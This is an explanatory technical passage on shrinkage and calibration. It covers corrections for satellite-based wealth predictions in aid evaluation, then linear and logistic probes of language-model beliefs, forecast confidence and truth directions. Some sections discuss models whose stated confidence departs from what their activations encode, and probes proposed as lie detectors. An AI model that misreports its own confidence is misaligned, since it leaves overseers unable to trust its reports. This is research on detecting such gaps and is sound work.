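Prediction-powered inference, which Angelopoulos and colleagues proposed in 2023, makes no assumption about k. It needs true values for some members of each group under study. The estimate for a group is

average output of the unlabelled members + average of (truth − output) among the labelled members

Suppose the network's average output for treated villages is 42.4, and a new survey of 100 of them finds that true wealth exceeds the output by 2.6 on average. The corrected estimate of average wealth in treated villages is then 42.4 + 2.6 = 45. This correction is valid only if the surveyed villages are a random sample of the treated villages and the network was not trained on them.

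Combining those labels with the outputs gives a more precise average than using the labels alone. Wealth scores have a standard deviation of 19, and an R² of 0.75 leaves errors with a standard deviation of about 9.6. If the group is as varied as the whole dataset, the average of 100 surveyed villages alone has a standard error of 1.9, while the corrected average has a standard error of about 1. But the surveys cost millions of dollars, and Pettersson and colleagues think new ones are unlikely after the 2025 cuts to USAID, which coordinated them.

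In 2022, Ratledge and colleagues proposed changing the training loss instead. They sort the training examples into fifths by true value, find the average error in each fifth, and add the square of the largest, multiplied by a chosen weight, to the usual squared error. This penalizes a network for overrating the poorest fifth, even if its other predictions are accurate. Pettersson and colleagues retrained their image network this way and obtained a response slope of 0.99, but R² fell to between 0.67 and 0.70. Dividing the original outputs by 0.79 would also lower R² to about 0.67, so retraining gained little over rescaling.

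### Where linear calibration overshoots

Pettersson and colleagues compared the methods in a simulation with known treatment effects, then on real aid projects, which they grouped into 29 combinations of a funder (the World Bank or China) and a sector such as health or transport. For each combination, they calculated the difference in average wealth between surveyed villages in districts with such a project and those in districts without one, three to eight years after the project. These differences mostly reflect where aid goes rather than what it achieves, but they can still be used to test the corrections because the surveys give the correct difference.

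The slopes below come from regressing the estimated differences on the true or surveyed ones, so 1 is ideal. (The published text calls the aid figures correlations, but the one for Tweedie's correction matches a slope in the appendix.)

| Method | Slope, simulation | Mean absolute error, simulation | Slope, aid projects | Mean absolute error, aid projects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 0.54 | 0.48 | 0.96 | 0.69 |
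| Linear calibration | 1.01 | 0.05 | 1.22 | 2.99 |
| Tweedie's correction | 1.00 | 0.04 | 1.00 | 0.57 |
| Prediction-powered, 10% labelled | 0.99 | 0.19 | 0.98 | 0.73 |
| Ratledge loss | 0.64 | 0.37 | – | – |

Linear calibration was nearly perfect in the simulation but was the worst method on the aid projects, where its error was more than four times that of the uncorrected outputs. Pettersson and colleagues varied the calibration set from 50 clusters to 5,000, and the slope stayed at 1.22 or 1.23, so a shortage of labels does not explain the large error.

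The uncorrected slope explains the observed figure of 1.22. The response slope across single clusters is 0.79, but the differences between aid groups had shrunk by only 4%, which is a slope of 0.96, and 0.96 divided by 0.79 is 1.22. For Chinese health projects, the difference was 19.7 points in the surveys and 19.4 in the uncorrected outputs. Dividing the uncorrected difference by 0.79 would raise it to 24.5.

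In the simulation, treatment affects the images only through wealth, so treated and untreated villages with equal wealth get the same output on average, as linear calibration requires. Real aid may not meet this condition. Suppose projects tend to go to places with paved roads, these places are richer on average, and the roads are visible from space. The network then gives places with roads higher outputs, so among equally wealthy villages, the treated ones get higher outputs on average, and the condition for dividing by k fails.

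At the other extreme, where the images completely reveal group membership, the best predictor has the right average in each group without correction, because if a group's average were wrong, adding a constant for that group would reduce the error. So a researcher should divide the difference between groups by k if the output is unrelated to group among cases with the same true value, and leave it uncorrected if the true value is unrelated to group among cases with the same output. Both conditions can't hold together except in trivial cases. The aid comparisons were close to the second condition, but researchers could learn that only from the surveyed differences.

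This also makes the success of Tweedie's correction harder to interpret. It rests on the same condition as linear calibration, and with Gaussian outputs and the right σ² it would have stretched the differences about as much, but it stretched them by only 4%. Part of the reason is that Pettersson and colleagues estimated σ² from the training data, where an overfitted network's errors are too small. When they estimated it from held-out data, the correction overshot, and did so more the longer the network had trained. They attribute this to overfitting and recommend the training estimate. That worked here, but without survey data for the treated and control villages, nobody could have checked which estimate was better.

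The correction worked less well on averages for administrative districts, where the surveyed and predicted figures come from the same clusters. It raised the slope from 0.83 to 0.90 and lowered the mean absolute error from 2.67 to 2.39. In districts with at least 100 clusters, the corrected slope was 0.99. In another version of the aid analysis, which adjusted for country, survey year and urban or rural setting, the correction reduced error only in comparisons with more than 200 treated clusters. Pettersson and colleagues suspect that in smaller comparisons, the noise the correction adds outweighs the bias it removes.

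### Comparing a model's beliefs under two prompts

A researcher might use a probe to test whether a prompt changes what a model believes. Suppose one prompt asks about car ownership neutrally and another mentions a recession first. The two prompts are the groups, and dividing the difference in probe outputs by k gives the difference in belief only if k and m are the same for both. Different wording can easily change either one, by shifting the activations along the probe's direction or by changing how much they vary with the belief.

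Suppose the model's belief for some towns is 60 under both the neutral prompt and the recession prompt, against an overall average of 50. If the slope of the probe's output on belief is 0.64 under the neutral prompt and 0.50 under the recession prompt, the outputs average 56.4 and 55.0. Mentioning a recession then appears to lower the belief by 1.4 points, and correcting for shrinkage by dividing by 0.64 increases this apparent drop to 2.2 points, even though the belief did not change.

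Buckmann and colleagues found a severe failure of this kind when they trained probes on statistics for whole US states and used them to estimate the same statistics for counties. This worked well for most statistics. For population, however, the probes on the Llama models tended to give larger counties lower estimates, so they ranked counties worse than chance. The response slope had changed sign between states and counties, and no calibration on states could have revealed it. A probe on Microsoft's Phi-3 did not have this problem.

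Checking k separately under each prompt requires labels, and the true values are unsuitable. A town's actual car ownership is the same under every prompt, so a change in the slope of the probe's readings on the true values could come from either the probe or the model's beliefs. Prediction-powered inference with true values as labels would do even worse, because it corrects the average under each prompt to the true average. The estimated difference between prompts would then be zero apart from sampling error, whatever the model believes.

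The labels therefore have to measure belief, and researchers usually use the model's own answer under each prompt. They can then train one probe on both prompts. The prompt can almost always be identified from the activations, usually by a simple linear rule. In that case, the errors of an unpenalized regression average zero under each prompt, so the difference between its average outputs already equals the difference between the average answers. Dividing by k would overshoot, as it did for the aid projects.

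But a researcher who trusts the answers could average them directly without a probe, since answers cost far less than household surveys. The probe is most useful when the researcher doesn't trust the answers. A prompt that tells the model to reply as a pessimist may lower every figure without changing the model's beliefs, and a probe trained on those replies will reproduce the pessimism. The researcher can instead train the probe only on answers to neutral prompts and then apply it to the pessimistic prompt, but this again requires k and m to stay the same.

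## Forecast probabilities and logistic probes

A belief about whether an event will happen is a probability, but the event either happens or doesn't, so the labels for a probe of such beliefs are zeros and ones. A researcher can check an output of 0.7 only by counting how often the predicted event happens in similar cases.

Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues (2026), in *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say*, probed Eternis-Forecaster 8B, a version of the open model Qwen3-8B further trained in forecasting. The questions come from the OpenForesight dataset. One example is where a rapper charged with a terror offence will have his first court hearing. Most prompts include several news articles. The model reasons in writing, gives a short answer and states the probability that this answer is right. Another language model then compares the answer with what happened and marks it correct or incorrect,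 which gives the label for the probe.

Each token of the prompt and the reasoning has its own activations, so the probe has to combine them. Sarfati and colleagues tried three ways. Mean pooling averages the activations over all tokens. Attention pooling takes a weighted average and learns which tokens to weight more heavily. Covariance pooling projects each token's activations onto two learned sets of 64 directions and averages the products of the projections over tokens, to capture which directions tend to be active together. A logistic regression then turns the pooled numbers into a probability. Only the mean-pooling probe is linear in the activations.

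They trained all three types of probe on each of the model's 36 layers and at seven points in the reasoning. Attention probes ranked forecasts well but were persistently overconfident, so the main results use a covariance probe trained on layer 21 at a point near the end of the reasoning.

### Calibration error and ranking

To compute expected calibration error (ECE), forecasts are sorted into bins by probability. ECE is the average gap between each bin's mean probability and its share of correct answers, weighted by the number of forecasts in the bin. If a tenth of the forecasts fall in a bin with a mean probability of 0.93 and 70% of them are correct, that bin adds 0.1 × 0.23 = 0.023 to the ECE.

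AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) measures ranking. It is the chance that a randomly chosen correct forecast was assigned a higher probability than a randomly chosen incorrect one, so 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect.

Sarfati and colleagues tested the forecaster on 302 new questions with ten answers each. They also tested it on two other sets, one from Sky Sports and one from Al Jazeera, whose themes and format differ from those of the training questions. In addition, they trained probes on two general-purpose models, GLM-4.7-Flash and GLM-4.5-Air.

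| Model and test set | ECE, probe | ECE, stated | AUROC, probe | AUROC, stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forecaster, OpenForesight | 0.044 | 0.093 | 0.756 | 0.758 |
| Forecaster, Sky Sports | 0.064 | 0.089 | – | – |
| Forecaster, Al Jazeera | 0.140 | 0.178 | – | 0.587 |
| GLM-4.7-Flash, OpenForesight | 0.054 | 0.287 | 0.768 | 0.669 |
| GLM-4.5-Air, OpenForesight | 0.102 | 0.255 | 0.783 | 0.691 |

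On the original distribution, the probe has half the calibration error of the forecaster's stated confidence but ranks forecasts no better. On the shifted sets, the probe's calibration advantage shrinks. Sarfati and colleagues don't report its AUROC on those sets, so how well it ranks forecasts there is unknown.

A probe can have a low ECE without any knowledge of individual cases. The forecaster is right about 37% of the time, so a probe that always answered 0.37 would have an ECE near zero and an AUROC of 0.5. *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models* (2026) reports indistinguishable ECEs of 0.036 to 0.043 for its three measures of confidence. But the measure based on agreement among a model's repeated answers had more than twice the resolution of stated confidence, meaning it was much better at separating groups of answers with different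 success rates.

### How probabilities shrink

A logistic probe's weighted sum is a log-odds, the natural logarithm of p/(1 − p), where p is the predicted probability. A probability of 0.5 has a log-odds of 0, and 0.9 has a log-odds of 2.2. The ridge penalty shrinks the weights, which also shrinks the differences in log-odds between cases. As in linear regression, the penalty normally doesn't apply to the constant, so the outputs move toward the average label, which here is the base rate, the share of positive labels.

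For the forecaster, a base rate of 0.37 corresponds to a log-odds of −0.53. An unpenalized output of 0.9 corresponds to a log-odds of 2.20, which is 2.73 higher. If the penalty halves this distance and the constant stays near −0.53, the log-odds falls to 0.83 and the output to 0.70.

Noise in the log-odds also makes outputs less extreme on average. Suppose the model's credence is 0.9, and the probe reads its log-odds with Gaussian noise that has a variance of σ². The readings average 2.2, but the probabilities computed from them don't average 0.9, because the S-shaped curve is flat near 1. Noise that raises the log-odds by 2 lifts the probability only to 0.985, while noise that lowers it by 2 cuts the probability to 0.55. A standard approximation is

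average probability ≈ the probability whose log-odds is (log-odds without noise) / √(1 + πσ²/8)

With σ² = 4, the divisor is √2.57 = 1.60. The log-odds falls from 2.20 to 1.37, so the outputs average 0.80. The approximation works because the logistic curve is close to a cumulative Gaussian, and averaging a cumulative Gaussian over Gaussian noise gives a divisor of exactly this form. The factor π/8 makes the two curves equally steep at the centre.

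The formula pulls averages toward 0.5, not toward the base rate. For a credence of 0.43, the penalty would lower the forecaster's output toward 0.37, while noise would raise its average toward 0.5. The noise also matters less if a researcher averages the log-odds of several readings before converting to a probability, since the average log-odds is still 2.2.

The same square root appears in the best possible prediction from limited data. *Theoretical characterization of uncertainty in high-dimensional linear classification* (Clarté, Loureiro and colleagues, 2022) studies labels generated from a Gaussian curve, where the optimal classifier divides its score by a square root that grows with uncertainty about the weights. As with the linear readings, this shrinkage helps predict single labels, but a researcher who wants the credence behind a group of readings has to undo it.

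### Why unpenalized logistic probes are overconfident

In ordinary linear regression, unpenalized weights are noisy but right on average. In logistic regression, they are also too large when there are many activations relative to the number of examples. Sur and Candès (2018), in *A Modern Maximum-Likelihood Theory for High-dimensional Logistic Regression*, simulated 4,000 examples with 800 features. The fitted weights were about 1.5 times the true ones on average, even though some rules of thumb consider five examples per feature safe. The extra features let the fit separate the training labels better than the real relationship does, so larger weights, which make the predictions more certain, reduce the training loss.

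The weights were also much noisier than expected. For a feature with no effect, the fitted weight had a standard deviation of 4.75, when classical theory predicts 2.66. Added up over 800 features, these errors give the log-odds of a new case a noise variance of about 4.5. The true log-odds in the simulation have a mean of 0 and a variance of 5, so

fitted log-odds = 1.5 × true log-odds + noise with a variance of 4.5

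For cases with a true probability of 0.9, the fitted log-odds average 3.3, which corresponds to a probability of 0.96. But the noise makes the average output less extreme, lowering it to 0.88 by the approximation above. The two biases nearly cancel, so a plot of average outputs against known probabilities will show little error at 0.9.

The result is very different for cases selected by the probe's output. The fitted log-odds have a variance of 1.5² × 5 + 4.5, or about 15.7, so the best estimate of the true log-odds is the fitted value multiplied by 1.5 × 5/15.7 = 0.48. For an output of 0.96, this estimate is 1.57, with a remaining variance of 1.4. Applying the approximation again shows that only about 78% of the cases to which the probe assigns 96% are positive.

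More data removes this overconfidence slowly, since halving it takes twice as many examples. *Don't Just Blame Over-parametrization for Over-confidence* (2021) shows that the calibration error of unpenalized logistic regression is proportional to the number of features divided by the number of examples, even when the logistic model is correct.

With still fewer examples per feature, the classes become separable. Scaling up the weights then always reduces the loss, so the weights grow without limit and the probabilities depend on when the software stops. In *RAPTOR*, Gao, Zhu and colleagues (2026) found a boundary that classified every training example correctly in 152 of 168 combinations of dataset and layer.

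### How researchers choose the penalty

In the setting that Clarté and colleagues analysed, probabilities are overconfident when the penalty strength λ is small and underconfident when it is large. An intermediate value balances the two biases, but a researcher can find it only by examining the probabilities.

Many researchers look at accuracy instead. RAPTOR, Gao and colleagues' probing method, standardizes the activations, fits a logistic probe at each of 100 values of λ, keeps the value with the highest validation accuracy, and refits on the training and validation data together. Across six language models and six datasets, this raised accuracy at the best layer by an average of 3.1 percentage points over a fixed λ.

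Accuracy depends only on which side of 0.5 each output falls, so multiplying every log-odds by three would not change it. In Gao and colleagues' Gaussian model, accuracy likewise depends on the learned weights only through the ratio between the part that points in the true direction and the part that doesn't. The search also starts at the strongest penalty and moves to a weaker one only when accuracy rises, so when two penalties tie, it keeps the stronger one, which compresses the outputs more. Ties are likely on an easy dataset such as Cities, where accuracy at the best layer is about 99%. A reader should therefore not treat an output of 0.8 from such a probe as a calibrated probability. The scale of the outputs doesn't matter for RAPTOR's purpose, which is to find a direction for steering a model, because the method discards the length of the weights.

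Log loss does depend on scale. It is −log p, where p is the probability the probe gave to the correct label. Sarfati and colleagues used it to decide when to stop training, keeping the version of each probe with the lowest loss on validation questions. They credit this with producing probabilities that needed no further calibration. However, it doesn't guarantee good calibration, since their attention probes were trained the same way and were still overconfident.

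### Rescaling on held-out data

The usual repair is Platt scaling. The researcher takes held-out cases and fits a logistic regression with the probe's log-odds as its only input:

new log-odds = a + b × (probe's log-odds)

Temperature scaling is a simpler version with a = 0 and b = 1/T, where T is the temperature. It makes the outputs less extreme when T is above 1 and more extreme when T is below 1. In the simulation by Sur and Candès, a temperature of about 2.6 turns 0.96 into 0.78. Correcting only for the inflated weights would give a temperature of 1.5, which is too low because it ignores the noise.

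The scaling has to be fitted to cases the probe was not trained on. On separable training data, every output is already on the right side of the decision boundary, so the best b would be infinite. If data are scarce, a researcher can fit the scaling to leave-one-out predictions instead of setting cases aside. *Prevalidated ridge regression is a highly-efficient drop-in replacement for logistic regression* (2024) does this for ridge regression, where a shortcut produces these predictions with little computation. *Optimal and Provable Calibration in High-Dimensional Binary Classification* (2025) gives conditions under which Platt scaling is calibrated in high dimensions and optimal under a broad family of error measures.

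Platt scaling can correct inflated weights and shrinkage from the penalty, and its intercept, a, can correct for a change in the base rate. As long as the slope, b, is positive, scaling keeps cases in the same order, so AUROC doesn't change. If the probe gives two forecasts the same output and only one is correct, no rescaling can separate them.

*Referential Uncertainty in Human--AI Collaboration* (2026) reports an extreme case. GPT-4.1 made 554 decisions with an average token probability of 0.973 and got 53% of them right. A temperature of 16.5 lowered the average to 0.531 and cut the ECE from 0.442 to 0.157. The average squared error of the probabilities fell from 0.439 to 0.271, still worse than the 0.249 from answering 53% every time. AUROC went from 0.644 to 0.623, a difference well within chance. It probably changed because the temperature acted on the model's scores for several options,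 and with more than two options, flattening the scores can change how cases rank by their top probability.

A single temperature also fails when the miscalibration is uneven. The forecaster's stated confidence is nearly right below 0.5, but answers given 0.75 are correct only 44% of the time, and those given 0.93 only 70%. No temperature can move 0.75 below 0.5. Platt scaling can match both points, with a = −1.04 and b = 0.73, but it then turns a roughly correct 0.30 into 0.16. Isotonic regression can fit this pattern because it allows any curve that never decreases.

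Recalibrating the stated confidence could remove much of the probe's advantage in the table, because the probe learned from the outcomes of roughly 50,000 forecasts while the stated confidence was left uncorrected. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026), isotonic regression cut the ECE of stated confidence in four models from 0.16–0.27 to 0.005–0.032. Sarfati and colleagues made this fairer comparison in one experiment, on competition mathematics with a version of Qwen3-8B trained to state calibrated confidence. The recalibrated statements had a slightly lower ECE than the probe (0.125 against 0.143), but the probe ranked answers better than any alternative (AUROC 0.929 against 0.865). For the forecaster, both signals rank equally well, and the probe's lower ECE mainly shows that it was trained on outcomes.

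### Calibrated to outcomes or to the belief

The output of a probe calibrated to outcomes estimates how often such cases come true. Suppose the model states a probability of 0.93 for an answer, the probe outputs 0.70, and 70% of such answers are correct. The model's credence may be 0.70, which it overstates in words. Or its credence may be 0.93, in which case the model is overconfident and the probe has learned from the labels how much to correct for that.

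The probe has the same ECE and AUROC in both cases. In the second case, the probe is wrong about the model's credence because it is well calibrated to outcomes. A researcher who expects the model to act on any forecast it holds with at least 80% confidence would predict from the probe that the model won't act, when in fact it would. Platt scaling on outcomes can't correct this, because it moves the probe's output toward 0.70 whatever the model's credence is.

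Sarfati and colleagues favour the first explanation and call the overconfidence "less a failure of self-knowledge than of self-report". The prompt gives some reason to doubt this, because it includes the scoring rule. The model's score depends on the squared error of its stated probability, so it does best by stating its actual credence. A model with a credence of 0.70 that stated 0.93 would lose 0.23², or about 0.05 points, per question on average. This is not decisive, because models don't always follow such incentives.

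Miao and Ungar (2026), in *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, fitted two ridge probes to Qwen2.5-7B's activations, one to predict how often the model answers a question correctly over 50 attempts and the other to predict the confidence it states. The held-out R² values were 0.55 and 0.85, respectively, and the two weight vectors were nearly perpendicular, with a cosine below 0.04. They conclude that the activations encode when the model is likely to be wrong, but its stated confidence doesn't reflect this.

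The angle alone is weak evidence for that, because in Mess3 two nearly perpendicular probes gave almost the same outputs. The two sets of activations also came from different prompts, one asking for an answer and the other for a confidence rating. Directions computed from differences between group averages avoid the problem with regression weights. Their cosine was as high as +0.26 when the model only rated its confidence and as low as −0.63 when it solved the problem and rated its confidence together. These values suggest two distinct signals, but a signal that predicts accuracy may simply reflect the difficulty of the question. Miao and Ungar showed that pushing activations along a stated-confidence direction changes the stated confidence, but they did not test whether pushing them along the accuracy direction changes what the model does.

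### Whether the probes follow the model's behaviour

Sarfati and colleagues have evidence that connects their probes to behaviour. They removed one article at a time from questions that came with news articles, which gave 1,303 cases. In another 489 cases, they added a misleading article written by a language model. Each time, they measured how far the forecaster's stated probability and the probe's output moved.

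The sizes of the two shifts had a rank correlation of 0.57, and the shifts went in the same direction in 84% of cases. On the removals alone, changes in the written reasoning had a rank correlation of only 0.22 with changes in the stated probability. In 107 cases, the stated probability moved noticeably after an article was removed, but the reasoning did not change. The probe still moved in the same direction as the stated probability in 79% of these cases.

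This is good evidence that the probe responds to whatever moves the model's forecast, including influences that don't appear in the reasoning. It is much weaker evidence about the level of the model's credence, because rank correlations don't depend on scale. The behaviour in these tests is also the model's stated probability, which is the report that the probe is supposed to improve on. The tests used an attention probe on layer 20, from the family that was persistently overconfident, rather than the well-calibrated covariance probe.

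Something in the prompt may also cause both shifts. The forecaster is right on 86% to 94% of questions when the articles contain the answer and on about 30% when they don't. Removing the article with the answer would lower the model's credence, but also the output of a probe that merely detects whether the prompt contains a plausible answer. Probes already reach an AUROC of about 0.76 at the end of the prompt, before the model has written any reasoning.

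The misleading articles could help separate the two readings. When a fabricated article makes the model more confident in a wrong answer, the probe's output should rise if it tracks the model's credence. It should fall if it tracks the chance of being right, provided the activations contain some sign of the fabrication. Sarfati and colleagues pool these cases with the removals, so the 84% doesn't show which happened. Regressing the signed probe shifts on the signed shifts in stated probability, separately for misleading articles and removals, would show both the direction and the relative scale.

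Other behaviour also suggests that correctness probes capture some of a model's confidence. In *No Answer Needed*, probes predict from the question alone whether a model will answer correctly, and their scores correlate strongly with the model's tendency to reply "I don't know". *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* found that stated confidence and a separate, better-calibrated measure each helped predict when models would decline to answer. Stated confidence still added information after isotonic recalibration to outcomes, so neither measure alone captures all the confidence the models act on.

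How well a probe tracks the truth and the model's behaviour can also change within a conversation. In *Not One Belief* (2026), a user tries to talk a model out of its answer. The AUROC of a probe for correctness fell from 0.85 before the attempt to 0.65 after it. Over the same turn, the probe became better at predicting whether the model would keep its answer. Recalibrating the probe to correctness after the attempt would pull its outputs toward the base rate, because they now predict correctness less well, and so would understate differences in how firmly the model holds its answers.

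## True and false statements: whether a calibrated probe gives the model's credence

A truth probe is a classifier, usually logistic, that uses a model's activations at the end of a statement, such as "The city of Chicago is in Canada", to predict whether the statement is true. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) describes a truth probe on layer 12 of Llama-3-8B that classified 94% of unambiguous test statements correctly.

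Platt scaling can make a truth probe's outputs match the share of statements that are true, but as with forecasts, this calibrates them to the facts rather than to the model's beliefs. An output between 0 and 1 is therefore not necessarily the model's credence. Researchers also usually train truth probes on simple facts that the model almost certainly knows. If the model's credences for these statements are all near 0 or 1, a calibrated output of 0.7 mostly reflects the probe's difficulty in reading the activations rather than doubt in the model.

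### Levinstein and Herrmann's objection

A truth probe may also track something that is only correlated with truth in its training data. Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, tested this with two existing methods on Meta's LLaMA 30B. The first, from Azaria and Mitchell, trains a small neural network on labelled statements. These cover topics such as animals, cities and companies, and few contain the word "not". On scientific facts, a topic left out of training, the probes were 81% to 83% accurate, depending on the layer. On negated facts, such as "The earth doesn't orbit the sun", they were only 37% to 41% accurate, worse than guessing. A probe unaffected by "not" would have scored about 18%. Adding the original facts and 550 negated statements about companies to the training data raised accuracy on the negated facts to only 53% to 60%.

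The second method, contrast-consistent search, uses no labels. Burns and colleagues designed it to find a probe whose outputs for a statement and its negation, p⁺ and p⁻, sum to 1 and are far apart. It minimizes

(1 − p⁺ − p⁻)² + (the smaller of p⁺ and p⁻)²

Levinstein and Herrmann's probes achieved a low loss but an accuracy of only 50% to 57%. On two of the three layers they reported, the outputs averaged at least 0.97 for affirmative statements and at most 0.04 for negated ones, although only about half of each were true. The probes had learned to detect negation. The loss also distorts the scale of the outputs by pushing them to the extremes even if the model is unsure, since outputs of 0.6 and 0.4 have a loss of 0.16, while 0.99 and 0.01 have a loss of 0.0001.

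Levinstein and Herrmann add that even accurate probabilities may not be the model's own. They imagine an investor whose only source of advice is an uncle who is always wrong about the stock market. The investor forecasts well by reversing every tip, but the forecasts are the opposite of what the uncle believes. Calibrating them to stock prices would not bring them closer to the uncle's beliefs.

In *The Geometry of Truth*, Marks and Tegmark (2023) answered part of this objection with simple statements about cities, translations and the sizes of numbers, some of them negated. They wanted to rule out that probes track how likely a text is. After "The city of Paris is not in", LLaMA-2-70B assigns "France" a higher probability than any other country, although that ending makes the statement false. For negated city statements, the correlation between truth and the log probability of the text was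 −0.63, compared with 0.85 for affirmative ones. A probe that tracked likely text would therefore do badly on the negated statements.

Marks and Tegmark found that in a middle layer of LLaMA-2-13B, the direction that separated true from false statements about cities was nearly perpendicular to the direction for their negations. The two aligned in later layers. They suggest that the activations also encode how closely two things are associated, such as Beijing and China. This feature correlates positively with truth in affirmative statements and negatively in negated ones, so training a probe on both kinds reduces the feature's influence on it. They also edited activations to make the models treat false statements as true and vice versa, which is evidence that the models use what the probes find.

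The probe they favour points from the mean activation of false statements to the mean activation of true ones. Its basic version has no fitting step that sets the scale of its log-odds. If the network stored every activation at twice the size, differences in the probe's log-odds would be four times as large. An output of 0.9 is therefore no evidence that the model's credence is 0.9, even if the probe's direction is right.

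### Four criteria for belief

*Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) proposes four criteria for calling something in a model's activations a belief. Each criterion is a matter of degree. The last column of the table adds what happens when a researcher applies the same increasing rescaling to all the outputs.

| Criterion | Requirement | Effect of rescaling |
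|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | The decoded beliefs are mostly right where the model should know the answer | Changes scores for probabilities, but not the ranking of statements |
| Coherence | The decoded beliefs obey logic and probability, and survive rewording | Can break or restore sums, but can't reverse an order |
| Uniformity | The same decoding works across subjects | None, if all subjects share the scale |
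| Use | The model relies on the representation to produce its output | Changes the credence assigned to an edit, but not the edit's effect |

Herrmann and Levinstein require that accuracy be measured with a proper scoring rule if the model has credences. Such a rule, for example squared error, rewards honest probabilities. They also suggest testing calibration on statements the model can't know, such as "The Milky Way has an even number of stars." These statements help check scale because a reasonable credence for them is about 0.5, not 0 or 1.

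Uniformity limits how much the rescaling can vary between subjects. Herrmann and Levinstein count a truth direction that flips between subjects as two different ways of decoding. By the same reasoning, a probe that needs its outputs stretched by 1.1 for cities and by 2 for medicine is less uniform than one that needs the same factor for both.

Rescaling can't fix a probe that tracks the wrong property. For example, a probe might track whether a statement is both true and easy to verify online. This property coincides with truth on almost any dataset that researchers can label, so accuracy alone can't rule it out. Coherence can't rule it out either, because the probability that a statement has the property and the probability that it lacks it always sum to 1. *Rethinking LLM Confidence*, by Matta, Naphade and Zou, found that on widely used measures of confidence, models gave logically easier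 questions lower confidence 31% of the time. Common ways of reducing calibration error left these ordering violations unchanged.

*LLM Beliefs Are in Their Heads* (Mendozza and Søgaard, 2026) tested all four criteria with linear probes on the residual stream (the main activations that pass from layer to layer) and on single attention heads, which move information between tokens. The results for accuracy were strong in large models. Steering the activations along the probes' directions reliably changed the models' behaviour, which supports the use criterion. Probes trained on diverse data found truth directions that were consistent across domains, which supports uniformity. Coherence, measured with calibrated probes and by applying probes across datasets, was only moderate. The results were most encouraging for single heads.

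These findings are better evidence that the probes have the right direction than that they have the right scale. Steering can reliably change behaviour even if the probe shows only 60% of the range of the model's credences. Coherence depends on scale more than the other criteria do, and its results were the weakest.

### Calibrated scores and the stability of beliefs

In *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models*, Dies, Fitelson and Eliassi-Rad (2026) asked whether a model keeps a belief when it considers that belief alongside other claims. They probed 12 models with 3 to 72 billion parameters. Their probes sort statements into true, false and neither, where "neither" covers statements about invented things, such as "The city of Norminsk is located in Jamoates". They then used a separate set of labelled statements to convert the probes' raw scores into calibrated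 probabilities.

Dies and colleagues state that calibration lets a reader interpret the scores as probabilities of the three labels, but is not enough to show that they represent a single credence the model holds. They call the scores estimates of the model's support for a statement.

The stability of a belief P was measured with sentences of the form "Given x, P", where x is another statement that the model does not reject. Stability is the share of these sentences for which a second probe's probability of "true" stays above a threshold. The threshold is the lowest probability of "true" among the statements that the first probe classifies as true. The typical model had an average stability of 0.88 for the locations of cities, 0.71 for the uses of medicines and 0.74 for the definitions of words.

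Shrinkage can affect these figures. By construction, only two ninths of the second probe's training examples have the label "true". If the probe got no information from the activations, its calibrated output would be 0.22 for every sentence. That is below the threshold, which must be at least one third, so every belief would look completely unstable. A second method that Dies and colleagues tried leaves out the probability of "neither" and compares only "true" with "false". An uninformative probe would then give 0.5 for every sentence, and any threshold below 0.5 would make every belief look completely stable. The scores from this method were bunched near 1, although both methods ranked beliefs in a similar order. Dies and colleagues therefore advise against interpreting the absolute values without considering the method that produced them.

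The calibrated probabilities were almost never exactly coherent. At most 0.21% of the pairs of statements met all the conditions. But the violations were usually small. Removing them typically took an adjustment of 1.5 percentage points per probability for cities, 5.2 for medicines and 6.2 for definitions.

Some evidence suggests that stability affects behaviour. Dies and colleagues paired beliefs that had similar probabilities but different stability, and had a simulated user challenge the model three times. The model's support for the less stable belief moved more in 30 of 36 combinations of model and subject, though the 95% confidence interval for the difference was entirely above zero in only 11. So two statements with the same calibrated output can differ in how firmly the model holds them.

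### A coherence check for shrinkage

Coherence can be used to measure shrinkage without knowing which statements are true. The following check is derived here and is not a published method.

Suppose the model gives a statement the credence p and its negation 1 − p. Suppose also that the probe shrinks every credence toward a base rate π, the share of true statements in its training data, by a factor s. The two outputs are then

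statement: π + s(p − π)

negation: π + s(1 − p − π)

When we add them, p cancels:

sum = 2π + s(1 − 2π)

With π = 0.3 and s = 0.6, the sum is 0.84 for every pair. If the credence is 0.9, for example, the outputs are 0.66 for the statement and 0.18 for its negation. The researcher knows π from the training labels and can solve for the shrinkage:

s = (sum − 2π) / (1 − 2π) = (0.84 − 0.60) / 0.40 = 0.6

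Dividing the output's distance from 0.3 by 0.6 and adding the result to 0.3 turns 0.66 back into 0.9. The new statements need no labels. Noise in the outputs makes the sum vary from pair to pair, so the researcher should average it over many pairs.

A logistic probe shrinks log-odds instead of probabilities, so the sum of its two outputs depends on the credence p. With the same base rate and factor, the sum is 0.89 when p = 0.9 and 0.83 when p = 0.5. But the two log-odds add up to 2(1 − s) times the log-odds of the base rate for any p. Here the base rate has a log-odds of −0.85 and the sum is −0.68, which again gives s = 0.6.

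The check fails when π is 0.5, because the outputs then sum to 1 whatever the value of s. A credence of 0.9 might shrink to 0.74 or 0.54, but the output for the negation would rise by the same amount. Most datasets of true and false statements are balanced, so a researcher would have to unbalance the training data to use the check. Even at π = 0.45, an error of 0.02 in the average sum changes the estimate of s by 0.2. The same algebra means that uniform shrinkage can't explain why a probe trained on balanced data gives sums other than 1, so the cause must be the model's credences or the way the probe reads negated sentences.

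Statements that are true or false by logic alone would let us estimate s at any base rate. If the model is certain that "the town has a bridge or it doesn't" is true and that "the town has a bridge and it doesn't" is false, the linear probe outputs 0.72 for the first and 0.12 for the second, and the difference, 0.60, is s. But such statements are unlike ordinary factual ones, and a probe trained on ordinary facts may respond to them differently.

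A model with incoherent credences defeats the check. Suppose a probe has no shrinkage at all, and the model gives a statement a credence of 0.70 and its negation 0.14. The outputs sum to 0.84, just as they do for a coherent model with s = 0.6. The researcher would then "correct" 0.70 to 0.97. More generally, if the two credences sum to 1 + e, the outputs sum to

2π + s(1 + e − 2π)

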